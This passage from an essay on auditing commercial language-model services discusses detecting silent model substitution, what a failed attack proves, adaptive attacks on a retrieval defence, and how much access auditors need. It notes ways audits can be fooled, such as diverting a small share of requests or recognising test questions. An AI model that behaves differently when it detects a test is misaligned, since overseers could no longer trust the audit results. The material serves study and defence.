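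Token probabilities make monitoring much cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes occurred randomly at that rate, a service would have about a 35% chance of changing within six months.

The method found only suspected changes, and it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. When asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and two other providers didn't reply. Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned token probabilities.

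The 2026 study needs only the reply itself. The method uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied at temperature zero, so that the service sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie. If the model has not changed and the tie is even, three later samples of such a prompt will all give the same token a quarter of the time. With five prompts, the chance that this happens for all of them is about 0.1%. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes, the replacement of the Mistral model, was confirmed in Together AI's public change log.

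All these tests require a sample from before the change or a trusted copy. Someone who first queries a help desk today can't use them to find out whether it changed last month.

Copies of the same model can differ even when the provider is honest, which makes the tests harder to interpret. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large differences between copies, even with a reputable provider, apparently because they ran on different software. When a provider sent only a fifth of requests to a substitute model, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the provider about as often as an honest one.

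*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports a similar problem when honest providers may choose their own temperature, default instructions and repetition penalties. After recalibration to tolerate these choices, adapted versions of Gao et al.'s test and Zhu et al.'s rank test never detected a provider that diverted 10% of 200 requests away from the advertised model. The company's own method first adjusts for shifts that affect all the replies, then counts individual replies that remain improbable under the advertised model. It detected the diversion at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, with ordinary user settings, it never detected the diversion of 10% of requests to a previous release of the same model, and it detected a 25% diversion only 7% of the time.

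*API-TAIL* did not include Fang and colleagues' method of asking for half-known numbers in its comparison. That method made no errors in its main test, but the test had only 16 honest controls, so by the bound used above, its false alarm rate could be as high as 17%.

A positive result for a question answering system may also mean that the corpus changed. A tester could reduce this ambiguity by including prompts that need no documents, such as a request to rewrite a sentence. If only the answers about the company's documents changed, the corpus or retriever would be the more likely cause.

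### What a failed attack is worth

Operators sometimes treat a failed attack as evidence that a system is robust. How much evidence it provides depends on the chance $s$ that the attack would have succeeded against a vulnerable system. If it never succeeds against a robust one, a failure multiplies the odds of robustness by

$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

If an attack breaks 90% of vulnerable systems, its failure against a system multiplies the odds that the system is robust by ten. Failure raises those odds by only 11% if the attack breaks 10% of vulnerable systems. Testers therefore need to try the attack on similar systems with known weaknesses before they can interpret a failure.

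Tests of a defence also need to include attackers who adapt to it. The defence in *TriShieldRAG* stopped nearly all attacks on one question set until the attacker took the defence's design into account. The original attack's low success rate reflected how poorly that attack suited the defence.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can show that failures exist but, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that none do. Someone with the parameters can compute gradients directly and look for failures in the model's internal representations. A failed attack of this kind is usually better evidence of robustness than a failed black-box attack, because $s$ is higher, but it still isn't proof. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a classifier could be practically indistinguishable from a robust one even though a slight change to any input would make it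 fail.

### Whether auditors need more than queries

Query-only testing is still useful, and Casper and colleagues don't claim otherwise. One repeatable wrong answer refutes a claim that the system always answers correctly, and checking it doesn't require the parameters. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) ran over 40 sets of tests on more than 50 models through queries alone, and found that GPT-4o was susceptible to adversarial prompts and that Gemini 2.0 had weaknesses in handling personal information. Newer models have since replaced both, but the results show that query-only tests can find specific faults in leading systems.

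Researchers disagree mainly about how much access auditors should have by default. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have access to parameters, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results whenever an audit needs to be thorough. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, propose query access as the minimum and would add more where a particular claim requires it. Their reasons are largely cost, secrecy and realism.

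Query tests are cheap, and an auditor can reuse them when the developer changes the model's design. A 200-request audit with *API-TAIL* costs less than $0.16 in fees, and hourly monitoring by token probabilities costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Searching for rare failures can still be expensive, because it takes about three million random questions to bound a failure rate at one in a million. Access that helps auditors find the fault directly may cost less overall.

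Secrecy is a stronger objection to wider access, because parameters and training methods are valuable and a leak could help attackers. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses through a restricted interface that prevents them from copying the parameters, or work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in person. They acknowledge that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure enough is an unsolved problem.

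Cen and Alur point out that the same training data or code can produce models that behave differently, so documents alone can't establish what the final model does. Queries test that model directly. But Cen and Alur overstate the case when they describe the results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice, because a provider can recognize test questions and treat them differently, or update the model after the audit.

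Query-only testing can understate the threat to a question answering system, although it seems realistic because most outside attackers have only queries. Some attackers can do more than an auditor restricted to questions. An attacker who has identified a public retriever can compute its gradients on their own copy, and one who can edit a source page doesn't need to query the system at all.

Search logs, retrieved passages and a record of updates may be more useful to ask for than model parameters. A company that rents a commercial language model for its help desk doesn't have the parameters, but it can usually provide these records, which would answer many of the questions about causes and changes without revealing anything about the model's design. A complete and accurate list of the corpus's documents would show the historian whether the help desk holds the essay.
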